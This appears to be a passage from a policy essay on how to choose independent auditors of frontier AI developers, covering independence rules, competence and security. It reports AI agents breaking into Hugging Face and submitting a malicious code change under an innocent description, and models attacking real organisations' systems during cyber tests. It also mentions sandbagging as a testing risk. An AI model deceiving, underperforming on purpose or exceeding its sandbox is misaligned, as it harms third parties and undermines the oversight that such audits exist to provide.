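An audit can itself lead to self-review. AB 1405, in the final text published by CalMatters, requires the auditor's report to describe, where appropriate, measures that would reasonably address each deficiency. If an auditor recommends a second reviewer for risky training runs and the developer adopts the idea, the auditor has to judge the following year whether its own suggestion worked. Making the recommendation probably doesn't count as having "materially designed" the control, but an auditor who had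 also written the staffing plan and the escalation rules would be much closer to having done so.

Unlike the other parts of independence, control over conclusions can be signed away in a contract the day before the audit starts. An auditor with no other ties to the developer loses its independence if it agrees that the developer must approve its report. This is a reason to make freedom from such control an eligibility condition as well as a matter of good contracting, so that an auditor that has signed such an agreement would not qualify.

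### How California rewrote its employment rule

In redrafting AB 1405, legislators replaced precise criteria with open-ended ones for several of these parts at once. CalMatters keeps a copy of each version.

| Version | Taking a job with the developer | Former employees of the developer | Financial ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Barred for 12 months after the audit | No rule | No interest beyond what the audit requires |
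| April 2025 | Barred for 12 months after the audit | Barred for 12 months, whatever their job | No interest except pay for the audit |
| August 2026, enacted in September | Barred only during the audit, including seeking or negotiating | Barred for 12 months if they had a material role in what the audit covers | No interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |

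The first version of AB 1405 had only the bar on later jobs. California generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from taking work, so the drafters expressly exempted this bar from that law. They added the bar on former employees in April 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that July, gave the same reason for both bars, "to prevent possible collusion".

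Neither bar was well drafted, because both applied to "the auditor", which the bill defined as a person, partnership or corporation. A corporation cannot be an employee, so it was unclear whether hiring one former employee of the developer would have disqualified the whole firm or only that person.

The Senate's appropriations committee then held the bill for a year. Senators replaced both bars by amendment on 25 August 2026, five days before the final votes. The Assembly's list of the Senate's changes includes the delay to 2029, the exemption for accountants and the new power to investigate, but omits the employment rules. The reason for rewriting them is therefore unclear, though a shortage of auditors is one plausible explanation.

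Under the enacted version, an auditor can ask the developer for a job days after signing a clean report. The rule against negotiating during the audit stops the two sides from discussing a salary while the auditor is still reading the files, but it does little about an auditor who hopes to be hired and never mentions it. The 12-month bar would have weakened that incentive, because a job at least a year away is a weaker reward and the developer may have lost interest by then.

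The change for former employees is easier to defend. A person who sold subscriptions for the developer has no reason to protect its safety team. The new rule also makes clear that the firm only has to keep the affected person off the audit. However, someone who ran the safety team 13 months ago could work on the audit under either rule.

The open-ended clause on interests and relationships could fill some of these gaps. An auditor with a job waiting at the developer after the report is finished has an "employment" relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. The clause may also cover a former safety chief who still holds shares. But a complainant would have to know about the arrangement, and the Government Operations Agency would have to agree with the complaint. Under the 2025 wording, the date on the employment contract would have decided the first case.

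### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the outside account of what the agents did. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They read parts of about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

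METR does well on financial independence. It took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate. According to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*, METR reported in August that it had raised $71 million in six months, and it declines money from the companies it evaluates and from their employees. The credits were worth about 0.6% of that sum. Paying for them would not obviously have made METR more independent, since it would then have paid $400,000 to the company it was investigating.

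Someone drafting strict criteria might still worry about credits. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and tokens (the units used to measure model use) for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A criterion could easily distinguish credits for an audit, which are a cost of the audit, from credits for an evaluator's other research, which are closer to a grant.

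The credits paid for GPT-5.6 Sol, which read most of the evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved in the attack. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased internal model, but 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the main dataset came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a summary of press coverage, describes it only as a model from the same family as the one that took part.

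METR disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no specific case of the model lying but could not rule it out. It also thought that reading about agents colluding might make collusion more likely.

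None of the eligibility rules adopted so far deals with an auditor's tools. A rule could bar auditors from using a developer's model to analyse evidence about that developer's models, but it might have made this inquiry impossible. Three people could not have read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens, and sending them to a rival company's model would have passed OpenAI's secrets to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided both problems, if one good enough was available. Failing that, a rule could require the auditor to have people, or a second model, check a random sample of the analysis. METR did spot-check the analysis but found it hard because the evidence made little sense without long stretches of context.

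OpenAI also controlled the conditions of the work. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked to add about whether the hacking benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The scope excluded how that behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate. OpenAI first offered two days on its premises, then invited the team back twice with more data and raised the speed limit on its model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. These decisions were generous and made METR's report much better, but they were at OpenAI's discretion.

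OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work, and it limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR edited the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. However, METR was free to state whether important information was missing, and it reported no important omissions beyond those noted in the text.

METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. METR acknowledges in a footnote that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Its Frontier Risk Report, published earlier in the year, explains that the need for good relations also influenced METR's decision to let companies drop out silently and led it to set a relatively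 high bar for contesting redactions.

METR had no shares in OpenAI, no fee and ample donations, but it still had a reason to be lenient because it relied on OpenAI to invite it back. Financial criteria do not address this problem. The EU Code's ban on "operational dependence" might, but every evaluator of unreleased models depends on the developer for access, so a regulator who read the ban that way could not approve anyone. A legal right of access would address the cause directly, since METR would have had less reason to worry about future invitations if OpenAI had been obliged to issue them.

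### Evaluators who work inside the developer

Evaluators depend more on a developer for access when they work inside its offices. In his 12 September essay, Dario Amodei pledged to embed evaluators at Anthropic and called on every frontier company to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to an embedded team of outside evaluators. The team would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how the company trains models.

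Anthropic announced the first team of embedded independent evaluators on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) counts an evaluator as independent if it holds no equity in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms for METR. Six METR staff have desks, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly that it considers the redactions excessive.

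These terms are clearly better on control over conclusions than those METR accepted at OpenAI in the summer. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports researchers' concern that laboratories could shape independent reviews by restricting publication, and the terms address much of it. But they apply only to the top level of a three-tier system. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval, while those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission. SecureBio would therefore not qualify as independent for that work under the criterion in the table above, regardless of its finances.

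Two of the terms are in tension with other parts of independence. According to Clubic, Anthropic generally withholds its models' architecture because the evaluators may also work for competitors. An evaluator with several clients depends less on each of them, but each client has more reason to keep secrets from it. The embedded team must also hide its work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's information, but METR as an organisation could still want to keep those projects.

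Four days after Amodei's essay, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI laboratories. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. Gyges also argued that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

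The point about social ties is fair, but hard to turn into a criterion. A rule against living with an employee of the developer is precise and easy to follow, but a rule against friendship would be vague and hard to follow because most specialists in the field know one another. A rule against sharing an office building falls between the two, and METR could stop sharing its building if an appointing body insisted.

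Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. They will also get to know, and probably like, the people whose decisions they assess. Rotating the team every year or two would limit this familiarity, but it would also replace people just as they had learned how the company works. To remove the dependence on Anthropic's invitation, the power to end the appointment would have to belong to someone other than the developer, such as a regulator.

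Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had mishandled sensitive company information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni added that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, a developer can limit what an evaluator learns without changing its contract, and no test of the evaluator's own independence would detect it.

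### Is a research partnership a "financial interest"?

Evaluators and developers often do research together, and from 2028 Illinois developers will have to decide whether a research partner may audit them. The answer probably depends on what the two exchange, but the Act does not define "financial interest" and no court has interpreted the phrase yet.

If an auditor and a developer split royalties from a monitoring tool, the auditor earns more when the developer's product sells. Such royalties and stock options are both financial interests on any ordinary reading. If the two only publish a paper together and exchange no money, the auditor may be reluctant to criticise its co-authors, but its interest is professional, and the Act would allow the audit.

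It is harder to say whether a research grant counts as a financial interest. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator $2 million to study deceptive behaviour in models. The developer's lawyers would argue, as they might about income from installing its models, that a grant is not an interest in the developer itself. A critic could reply that the Act expressly allows the developer to pay for the audit, which would hardly be necessary if payments could never be a financial interest, and that it contains no similar permission for grants. The lawyers could answer that the clause is there to stop the fee from depending on results. The lawyers' narrower reading seems slightly more likely to prevail because it fits the everyday meaning of the term, but an auditor with a large grant would be taking a risk. Free credits for joint research raise the same question and are also harder to value.

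California avoids the problem by covering any "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship", so nobody there needs to decide whether a partnership is financial. The test is whether it would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's judgement. That is the right test, though two sensible officials could reach different answers. If the partners had built the safeguard being audited, the rule on self-review would settle the matter without any inquiry into money. Illinois could get much of the same benefit by listing what counts as financial: shares, options, loans, royalties, and grants or credits above a stated annual value.

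### What happened when auditors could not choose their clients

All these criteria are meant to select auditors who will resist pressure from the client that chooses and pays them. An alternative is to have someone other than the client choose and pay the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat.

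The state required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their air and water pollution every year and report to the environmental regulator. Each plant normally picked its own auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it. The researchers took 473 plants and randomly assigned 233 of them to a different system, leaving 240 under the old one. In the new system:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random
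- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund
- independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, a procedure called a back-check
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate emissions. The researchers' own measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. The false readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the heaviest polluters.

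The auditors in both groups came from the same pool, which the regulator had approved. Some worked in both groups, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the client had not hired them. Since these auditors had the same qualifications and character at every plant, the difference must have come from the way the researchers chose, paid and checked them. This evidence is uncomfortable for anyone drafting eligibility criteria, because the reports on half the plants were wrong even though the regulator had approved the auditors.

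Every auditor in the experiment had passed the regulator's test, so the results don't show how unqualified auditors would have behaved or whether eligibility matters. The researchers also changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of random assignment from that of central payment or back-checks.

The method would be harder to apply to frontier AI. A second technician can measure emissions from the same chimney and compare the results. An evaluator can likewise rerun a test on a model, but much of an audit consists of judgements that cannot be checked against a true value, such as whether a company's monitoring would catch a deceptive agent. Random assignment also needs auditors who are roughly interchangeable. A lottery among a few dozen organisations could assign biologists to examine a company's cyber defences, so each specialty would need its own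 lottery, and some specialties may contain only two or three organisations.

Central payment needs no such pool. Developers could pay a levy into a fund, and a public body could use it to commission the audits. Back-checks could cover the repeatable parts of an audit, such as test results and samples of files. Either reform would make the auditor's independence less critical, because a firm has less to gain from being lenient if it expects no further business from pleasing the developer or if it expects someone to check its work.

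### Brundage's safeguards and the cost of total independence

Brundage and colleagues combine both approaches. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. They propose standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

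Disclosure is the weakest of these on its own. METR disclosed that relationships influenced some of its judgement calls, but readers of its report cannot tell which ones. Standard terms would have more effect. If every developer had to offer the same access, time and publication rights, the three-week bidder in the earlier example would lose its main selling point. Payment is the hardest to change, because somebody has to supply the money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". Donations support METR for now, but donors can have their own views. El Destape reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has criticised METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

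Robin Bloomfield's objection that excluding everyone with a past connection could leave very few experts applies directly to METR. Its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A lifetime ban on former employees would exclude her, and a ban on anyone who relies on developers for access would exclude METR and its competitors entirely. The paper by Brundage and colleagues has contributors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who have direct experience of this problem but also an interest in rules that their employers can meet.

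Making every independence criterion absolute would exclude too much expertise, but some criteria exclude very little. An excellent evaluator knows just as much about models after she sells her shares, works for a fixed fee and refuses to let the developer approve her conclusions, so strict, precise rules make sense for those criteria. Bars on former employees exclude more expertise, because these people are often the ones who know where a developer's safeguards are weak, and some of that knowledge goes out of date during a long cooling-off period. A 12-month bar limited to the person's own former area, as in AB 1405, is a reasonable compromise for now.

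The kind of consortium that Brundage and colleagues suggest could further reduce the expertise lost to independence rules. A recent employee of the developer could brief the team on how the developer's monitoring works and where to look, while colleagues who haven't recently worked there choose the tests and write the conclusions. The report would disclose her past job. Under AB 1405, the auditor would have to ask the agency whether someone who briefs the team counts as assigned "to perform" the audit.

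## Technical and auditing competence

The consortium that Brundage and colleagues suggest would also help with the more basic problem that few organisations can both test models and gather enough evidence to sign an opinion on whether a company followed the rules. An audit of a frontier developer needs both skills, and someone excellent at one may be of little use at the other.

### Testing a model and signing an opinion

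Testing depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. If a model solves 30 of 100 hacking problems, the other 70 may be beyond it, or the test may have understated its ability. The tester may have worded the instructions badly or allowed too little time, the model may have refused some problems, or a software bug may have marked correct answers wrong. The model may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Under the European Commission's Code of Practice, evaluations must use state-of-the-art techniques to guard against such errors, and must elicit at least as much from the model as the people likely to misuse it could.

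A tester also has to understand the risk itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the example of "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model searches for hidden text in a computer system. These may measure the ability to attack a real network, or only the ability to solve puzzles. Likewise, a test about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. The Forum found that people who combine strong elicitation skills with deep knowledge of a risk "remain scarce", so even the testing part of an audit often requires two kinds of specialist.

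An auditor's skill is in applying a rule to reach a conclusion that would survive a challenge. The Illinois General Assembly requires the audit report to describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The lead auditor, who signs to certify the results, has to decide how many releases to sample, whether to accept an executive's account without supporting documents, and whether one late approval in twelve is material.

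Much of the auditor's work comes before checking compliance, because companies' safety frameworks are often vague. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests translating the framework into a list of controls that a reviewer can check individually. For example, a promise to test for dangerous capabilities before release could become three controls: a dated test plan, results that predate the release, and a decision signed by someone with the power to stop the release. Some commitments are too weak to check, such as the statement in Anthropic's framework that the company "may also solicit external expert input", which the company would satisfy whether or not it sought any.

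A good auditor could check all three controls without knowing whether the tests were any good. Someone skilled at testing models might see within an hour that they were too easy, but never notice that the signature came two days after the release.

### How the candidates compare

Homewood and colleagues rated six types of organisation that might review a developer's compliance with its own framework.

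| Reviewer | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | High | High |
| Model evaluators, such as METR | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
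| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

No type of auditor rates high on both AI expertise and compliance reviews. AI audit firms, which do work such as checking hiring software for bias, rate medium on both. But most of their clients use AI rather than build frontier models, and have never needed the firms to protect secrets as valuable as a frontier developer's. Law firms are good at interviewing witnesses, and lawyer-client privilege may protect what they find, though the privilege helps the developer more than the public.

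These ratings date from May 2025 and are the authors' own judgements; the authors include Miles Brundage and a METR researcher. Evaluators scored low on compliance reviews because they had never done one. METR has since assessed how several companies use and monitor AI internally, and has investigated the Hugging Face incident on OpenAI's premises. Both jobs required METR to draw conclusions about a company from its internal records, so although neither was a compliance audit, the "low" rating now looks a little harsh.

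Rating whole categories also hides differences within them. Homewood and colleagues rate the AI expertise of consulting firms as low and list Accenture among them, but Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic chose, specialises in AI. An appointing body could use the table to see which skills a bidder probably lacks, but it would still have to assess each bidder individually.

Homewood and colleagues suggest using a Big Four accounting firm alone for a minimal review, limited to material such as organisation charts and published policies. A more ambitious review would add an evaluation firm. Illinois would require more than the minimal review, because the auditor there must also check the developer's public statements about catastrophic risk. An accounting firm could confirm that a company obtained the test result it published, but would struggle to judge whether that result shows that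 the model is safe.

Two firms can work together under separate contracts, as a consortium, or with one as the other's subcontractor. Homewood and colleagues warn that such arrangements cost more to set up and can make it unclear who is responsible for the conclusions. Subcontracting probably suits Illinois best, because one lead auditor has to sign. The paper also advises against using reviewers that sell the developer other services, including model evaluations. METR would meet this standard because it takes no fees from developers, but a commercial laboratory that had tested the developer's models for a fee would not, even if it knew them as well as anyone outside the company.

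### Credentials, track record and set tasks

An appointing body can judge candidates by their qualifications, by their past work, or by giving them a problem to solve.

**Credentials** such as an accountancy licence or a doctorate in virology take an official only minutes to confirm. But no generally accepted licence covers the testing of frontier models, so officials have to rely on qualifications from related fields. A virologist may never have run a model evaluation, and some of the best evaluators may have no relevant degree. The EU Code allows for equivalent experience, which helps self-taught evaluators, but someone still has to decide what counts as equivalent.

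A track record is better evidence because it shows the auditor's actual work. An official who reads METR's published reports can see how it designs experiments and how candid it is about their weaknesses. However, developers decide who may examine unreleased models, so a critic they never invite can't build up a record and will look inexperienced. Past reports are also hard to grade. A report that finds no problems looks much the same whether the auditor was careful or careless, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that the lack of technical standards makes it difficult to compare different assessors' results.

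California's new laws should make auditors' past work easier to judge. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep the documents supporting their results for at least ten years, so an investigator could check whether an old clean report was supported by any evidence (bill text, CalMatters). SB 813 requires each independent verification organisation that California designates to report annually to the state agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation (law summary, CalMatters).

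**A set task** gives every candidate the same problem, with an answer the examiner already knows. Similarly, organisers in other fields send testing laboratories the same sample and compare their results. This method can show that an unknown newcomer is better than a famous firm, which the other two methods rarely can. It doesn't test skills that the task doesn't require, and it can't predict how a candidate will behave when a client is paying. The Gujarat auditors who misreported pollution for the plants that hired them would probably have passed a skills test.

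None of the six instruments adopted so far requires a set task, perhaps because it is more expensive than checking credentials or past reports. An agency with few staff could use those two checks to shortlist applicants for the task, and let newcomers without a record take it without being shortlisted.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 certifies

The most developed credential for AI auditors is ISO/IEC 42006:2025, an international standard published in July 2025 that sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems (ISO, 2025). These requirements add to those in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to certifiers of all kinds of management systems. To be certified, a company sets up an AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001, with policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and regular internal reviews, and then passes an audit by the certification body.

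The final draft from ISO/IEC (2025) has clauses on conflicts of interest and on liability and financing. On competence, it has three clauses, which cover the general technical knowledge staff need, how to determine what specific technical knowledge is required, and how auditors demonstrate their knowledge and experience. Its subjects include ethics, data quality, risk and transparency, according to *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), a notice from EVS, the Estonian standards body. ISO/IEC 17021-1 suggests several ways to evaluate auditors, including records, interviews, observation and examinations, so a certification body may give its staff a practical test but doesn't have to.

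Meeting all these requirements is good evidence of a body's auditing skill. Its staff should know how to sample records, question managers and write up a failure to follow procedure. But they examine a management system, and the scope published by IEC (2025) covers organisations that "provide, develop or use AI systems", so the same certifier could audit both a bank that uses a chatbot and a frontier developer. At the developer, it would check that the company has a procedure for testing models and follows it. It could do that well even if nobody on its staff had ever elicited a dangerous capability from a model or could tell when a test had missed one.

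People who consult California's register, where auditors must list their accreditations, might see ISO/IEC 42006 and wrongly assume that it shows the auditor can test models.

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, would be a closer match for evaluators. Laboratories are accredited under it for specific types of test and must compare their results with those of other laboratories where possible. An accreditation body could apply the standard to model evaluators, but it would need agreed test methods, and few exist.

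### Does the profession exist?

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue that the Illinois Act "describes a profession that does not exist". They point out that it provides for no licence, certification, registry or board that could admit auditors and discipline bad ones. Their newspaper column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, appeared three weeks after the governor signed the Act. They co-founded AIQA Global, an AI governance and assurance company, so they have a commercial interest in the new profession.

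According to the column, the large accounting firms know how to audit a company against a written set of controls and can hire technical staff, but they will struggle to fit that staff's work into a method that meets auditing standards. Evaluation laboratories have the technical knowledge, but they test models rather than attest to compliance, and many do research with the companies they would examine. The Act forbids financial interests, and a joint paper with no money involved is probably not one, so Malackowski and Malackowski go too far when they describe such relationships as the one arrangement that the Act forbids.

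In their column, Malackowski and Malackowski argue that professions normally form after a technology arrives and someone finds a way to measure it, so they don't conclude that Illinois made a mistake. In 1894, when electrical equipment was burning down buildings, an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago to test it. That laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories. The Chicago Board of Trade had earlier introduced standard grades for grain, so buyers no longer had to inspect every wagon. After the 1929 crash, the Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934 set out who was qualified to examine companies' accounts.

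One reply is that existing organisations could combine to provide the competent audits Illinois needs in 2028. An accounting firm with an evaluation laboratory as its subcontractor would have most of the skills, even if nobody called the combination a profession. The historical examples in the column support this. New York began licensing certified public accountants in 1896, so the Securities Acts gave a compulsory market to a profession that already existed. Underwriters Laboratories, by contrast, started testing before its field had a profession.

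Another reply is that some of the missing institutions exist or are on their way. California will have its register, and designation under SB 813 is meant to ensure that verifiers have "appropriate expertise" and "use credible methodologies", in the words of the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author. BABL AI, a specialist audit firm that supported AB 1405, sent its founder to testify for the bill, and he also represented an international association of algorithmic auditors. (BABL AI sells audits, so it has much the same interest as AIQA Global.)

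These replies address the concern about skills better than the concern about discipline. Accountants answer to their state licensing boards, but if a laboratory or consultancy does a poor job on an Illinois audit, no professional body can stop it from doing another. Neither of California's laws changes that, since a firm that lost its registration or designation there could keep auditing in Illinois. Malackowski and Malackowski are right about this gap, which will matter most in the first few years, when a developer has little besides its own opinion for deciding whether an auditor has "demonstrated competence".

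### Person, team or firm

The Illinois test applies to the firm, which must have "experience employing or contracting with" safety experts. A consultancy that hired two model evaluators in 2026 and lost both in 2027 would still meet the test in 2028, even if nobody left there could read an evaluation report critically. On a literal reading, a new firm started by three leading evaluators would fail, because the firm has never employed anyone. A court would probably count the founders' own expertise, but a cautious developer might hire the consultancy instead.

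The wording is partly reasonable, because managing specialists is a skill, and an auditor who has never worked with model evaluators may not know what to ask them for. It works as a minimum requirement for the firm, as long as something else ensures that the people doing the audit are qualified.

California's test requires the members of the audit team to "collectively possess" the skills the audit needs. No member needs every skill, and an expert who has left no longer counts. But a team can meet this wording without using those skills, for example if the only member who understands evaluations is a junior whom the lead auditor ignores.

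AB 1405 also requires the audit report to describe matters within its scope that the auditor did not assess. A team with no biologist could therefore state that it left out the biological tests. That is better than pretending to have covered them, but if the agency accepted such statements too readily, auditors could disclose a gap in their skills instead of filling it.

The EU Code also applies its test to evaluation teams, which must combine technical expertise with "relevant domain knowledge of the systemic risk". A team qualified to test for cyber risks therefore doesn't automatically qualify to test for biological ones. The Code lets a developer rely on outside evaluators' own assurance that they have enough staff, but a developer that wants the work finished has little reason to question that assurance.

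Few rules so far test individual auditors. Requiring a licence from everyone on the team would exclude specialists who might join one audit every three years. The lead auditor is different because she signs the report and has to judge everyone else's work. She should know enough to ask why a score was low and to recognise an evasive answer, but she doesn't need to run an evaluation herself. Accounting standards already impose a similar requirement: accountants who rely on an outside specialist must assess the specialist's competence and whether the work is adequate for the audit. The Illinois Act requires the lead auditor's signature but sets no personal qualifications for the role, which seems the easiest omission to fix.

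### A test with planted faults

A set task could examine both skills together. In this example, all the numbers are invented. A state agency creates a fictional developer, with a safety framework, records of 12 model releases, 400 pages of test results and a small model on which candidates can rerun the tests. Actors play three of its employees. Each candidate team has two weeks to audit the company. The agency has planted 30 faults, ten of each kind:

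- **File faults.** An executive approved a release two days after it happened. The company changed its framework and took 45 days to publish its reasons, when the Illinois Act allows 30.
- **Testing faults.** The scoring program marks a correct answer wrong if the model adds a full stop. A hacking test contains only puzzles.
- **Joint faults.** The framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 50 per cent on a certain test. One model solved 94 of 200 problems, or 47 per cent, and the company added none. But it had counted 20 refusals as failures. With better instructions the model solves 18 of those 20, which raises its score to 56 per cent.

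In the last case, an accountant who compares the documents sees a score below the threshold and no safeguards, which the framework allows. An evaluator can tell that the score is nine points too low. Someone has to connect these two findings to reach the serious one, that the company released a model without safeguards its own framework required. The Frontier Model Forum recommends rerunning tests when a result falls close to a decision threshold, as this one did.

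The file also contains ten harmless oddities, such as a form in an outdated format, so a team can't score full marks by reporting everything. Homewood and colleagues warn that passing a company that broke its framework gives false comfort, and that failing one that followed its framework brings it undeserved criticism.

| Invented results | File faults found | Testing faults found | Joint faults found | Oddities wrongly reported |
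|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Evaluation laboratory | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Both working together | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

If the agency set a single pass mark of 15 faults out of 30, the laboratory would pass with 16, despite missing most of the file faults. A better rule would require at least seven faults of each kind and allow at most three false alarms, a standard that only the joint team meets.

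Ten faults of each kind is a small sample, so luck affects the result. If every fault is equally hard to find and finding one doesn't help with the next, a good team with an 80 per cent chance of spotting each fault would find at least seven in each of the three categories only 68 per cent of the time. A mediocre team, with a 60 per cent chance per fault, would do so 6 per cent of the time. Allowing one resit with a fresh file would raise the good team's chance of passing to 90 per cent and the mediocre team's to 11 per cent. The resit looks worthwhile, although the agency would need to write a second file.

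Candidates in such a test know there are faults to find, but real auditors may spend weeks on records that are in perfect order, and their attention will wander. The answers would also leak, and the faults would need replacing regularly as evaluation methods changed.

Writing the test might be the hardest part. Planting a convincing joint fault takes both of the skills the agency is testing for, so the agency would need help from experienced evaluators and auditors. Those people could not then sit the test themselves, and the field has only a few dozen organisations, so the agency could not exclude many of them.

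## Security, confidentiality and the choice between public and private auditors

In the test with planted faults, candidates would work with a small model and a fictional company's files, so a careless team could do little harm. In a real audit, they may need access to a developer's most valuable secrets or to a model that can attack other people's computers. Even a highly competent auditor may therefore be unsuitable if it can't be trusted with that access.

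### Why auditors need dangerous material

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes model tests by how much the tester can see. In a black-box test, the tester sends the model questions and reads its answers, as a customer would. In a white-box test, the tester also examines the model's internal workings. Grey-box tests fall in between. White-box work often requires the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

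Auditors also need access to models that the public can't use. Tests are most useful before release, while the developer can still fix the problems. A model that refuses to help with hacking will score badly however capable it is, so cyber evaluators work with versions whose safeguards the developer has reduced, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. Stein and colleagues point out that the results are sensitive too, because they can show others how to misuse a model and might end up in the training data of later models.

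For evaluations under the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access the developer's employees have. It may also require the developer to turn off logging where necessary, so that the developer can't track what the evaluators do.

An auditor that holds a model's weights should have to show that it can defend them, for instance by passing an outside firm's penetration test in the past year. An auditor that only uses the weights on the developer's machines should have to show much less. Confidentiality duties are a small burden and can apply to every auditor, but vetting staff is a larger one. Stein and colleagues suggest security clearances for grey- and white-box audits of highly capable models, but a clearance can take months, and a government may refuse one to a foreign researcher. Someone who checks approval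 dates in the developer's office needs neither a clearance nor a secure laboratory. Anyone who runs a model that can hack has to keep it contained, which two well-known testers failed to do in 2026.

### The tests that reached real companies

Irregular is a start-up in Tel Aviv with about 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. It tests the hacking abilities of unreleased models. During its exercises, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations.

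Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how models broke into real organisations' systems during testing. Anthropic's instructions told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The connection was in fact open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither knew. Models looking for a fictional target came across real systems and attacked those instead. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained access to an outside organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

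In August, Anthropic found a seventh run, from January 2026, that its search had missed. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, but later concluded that the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet.

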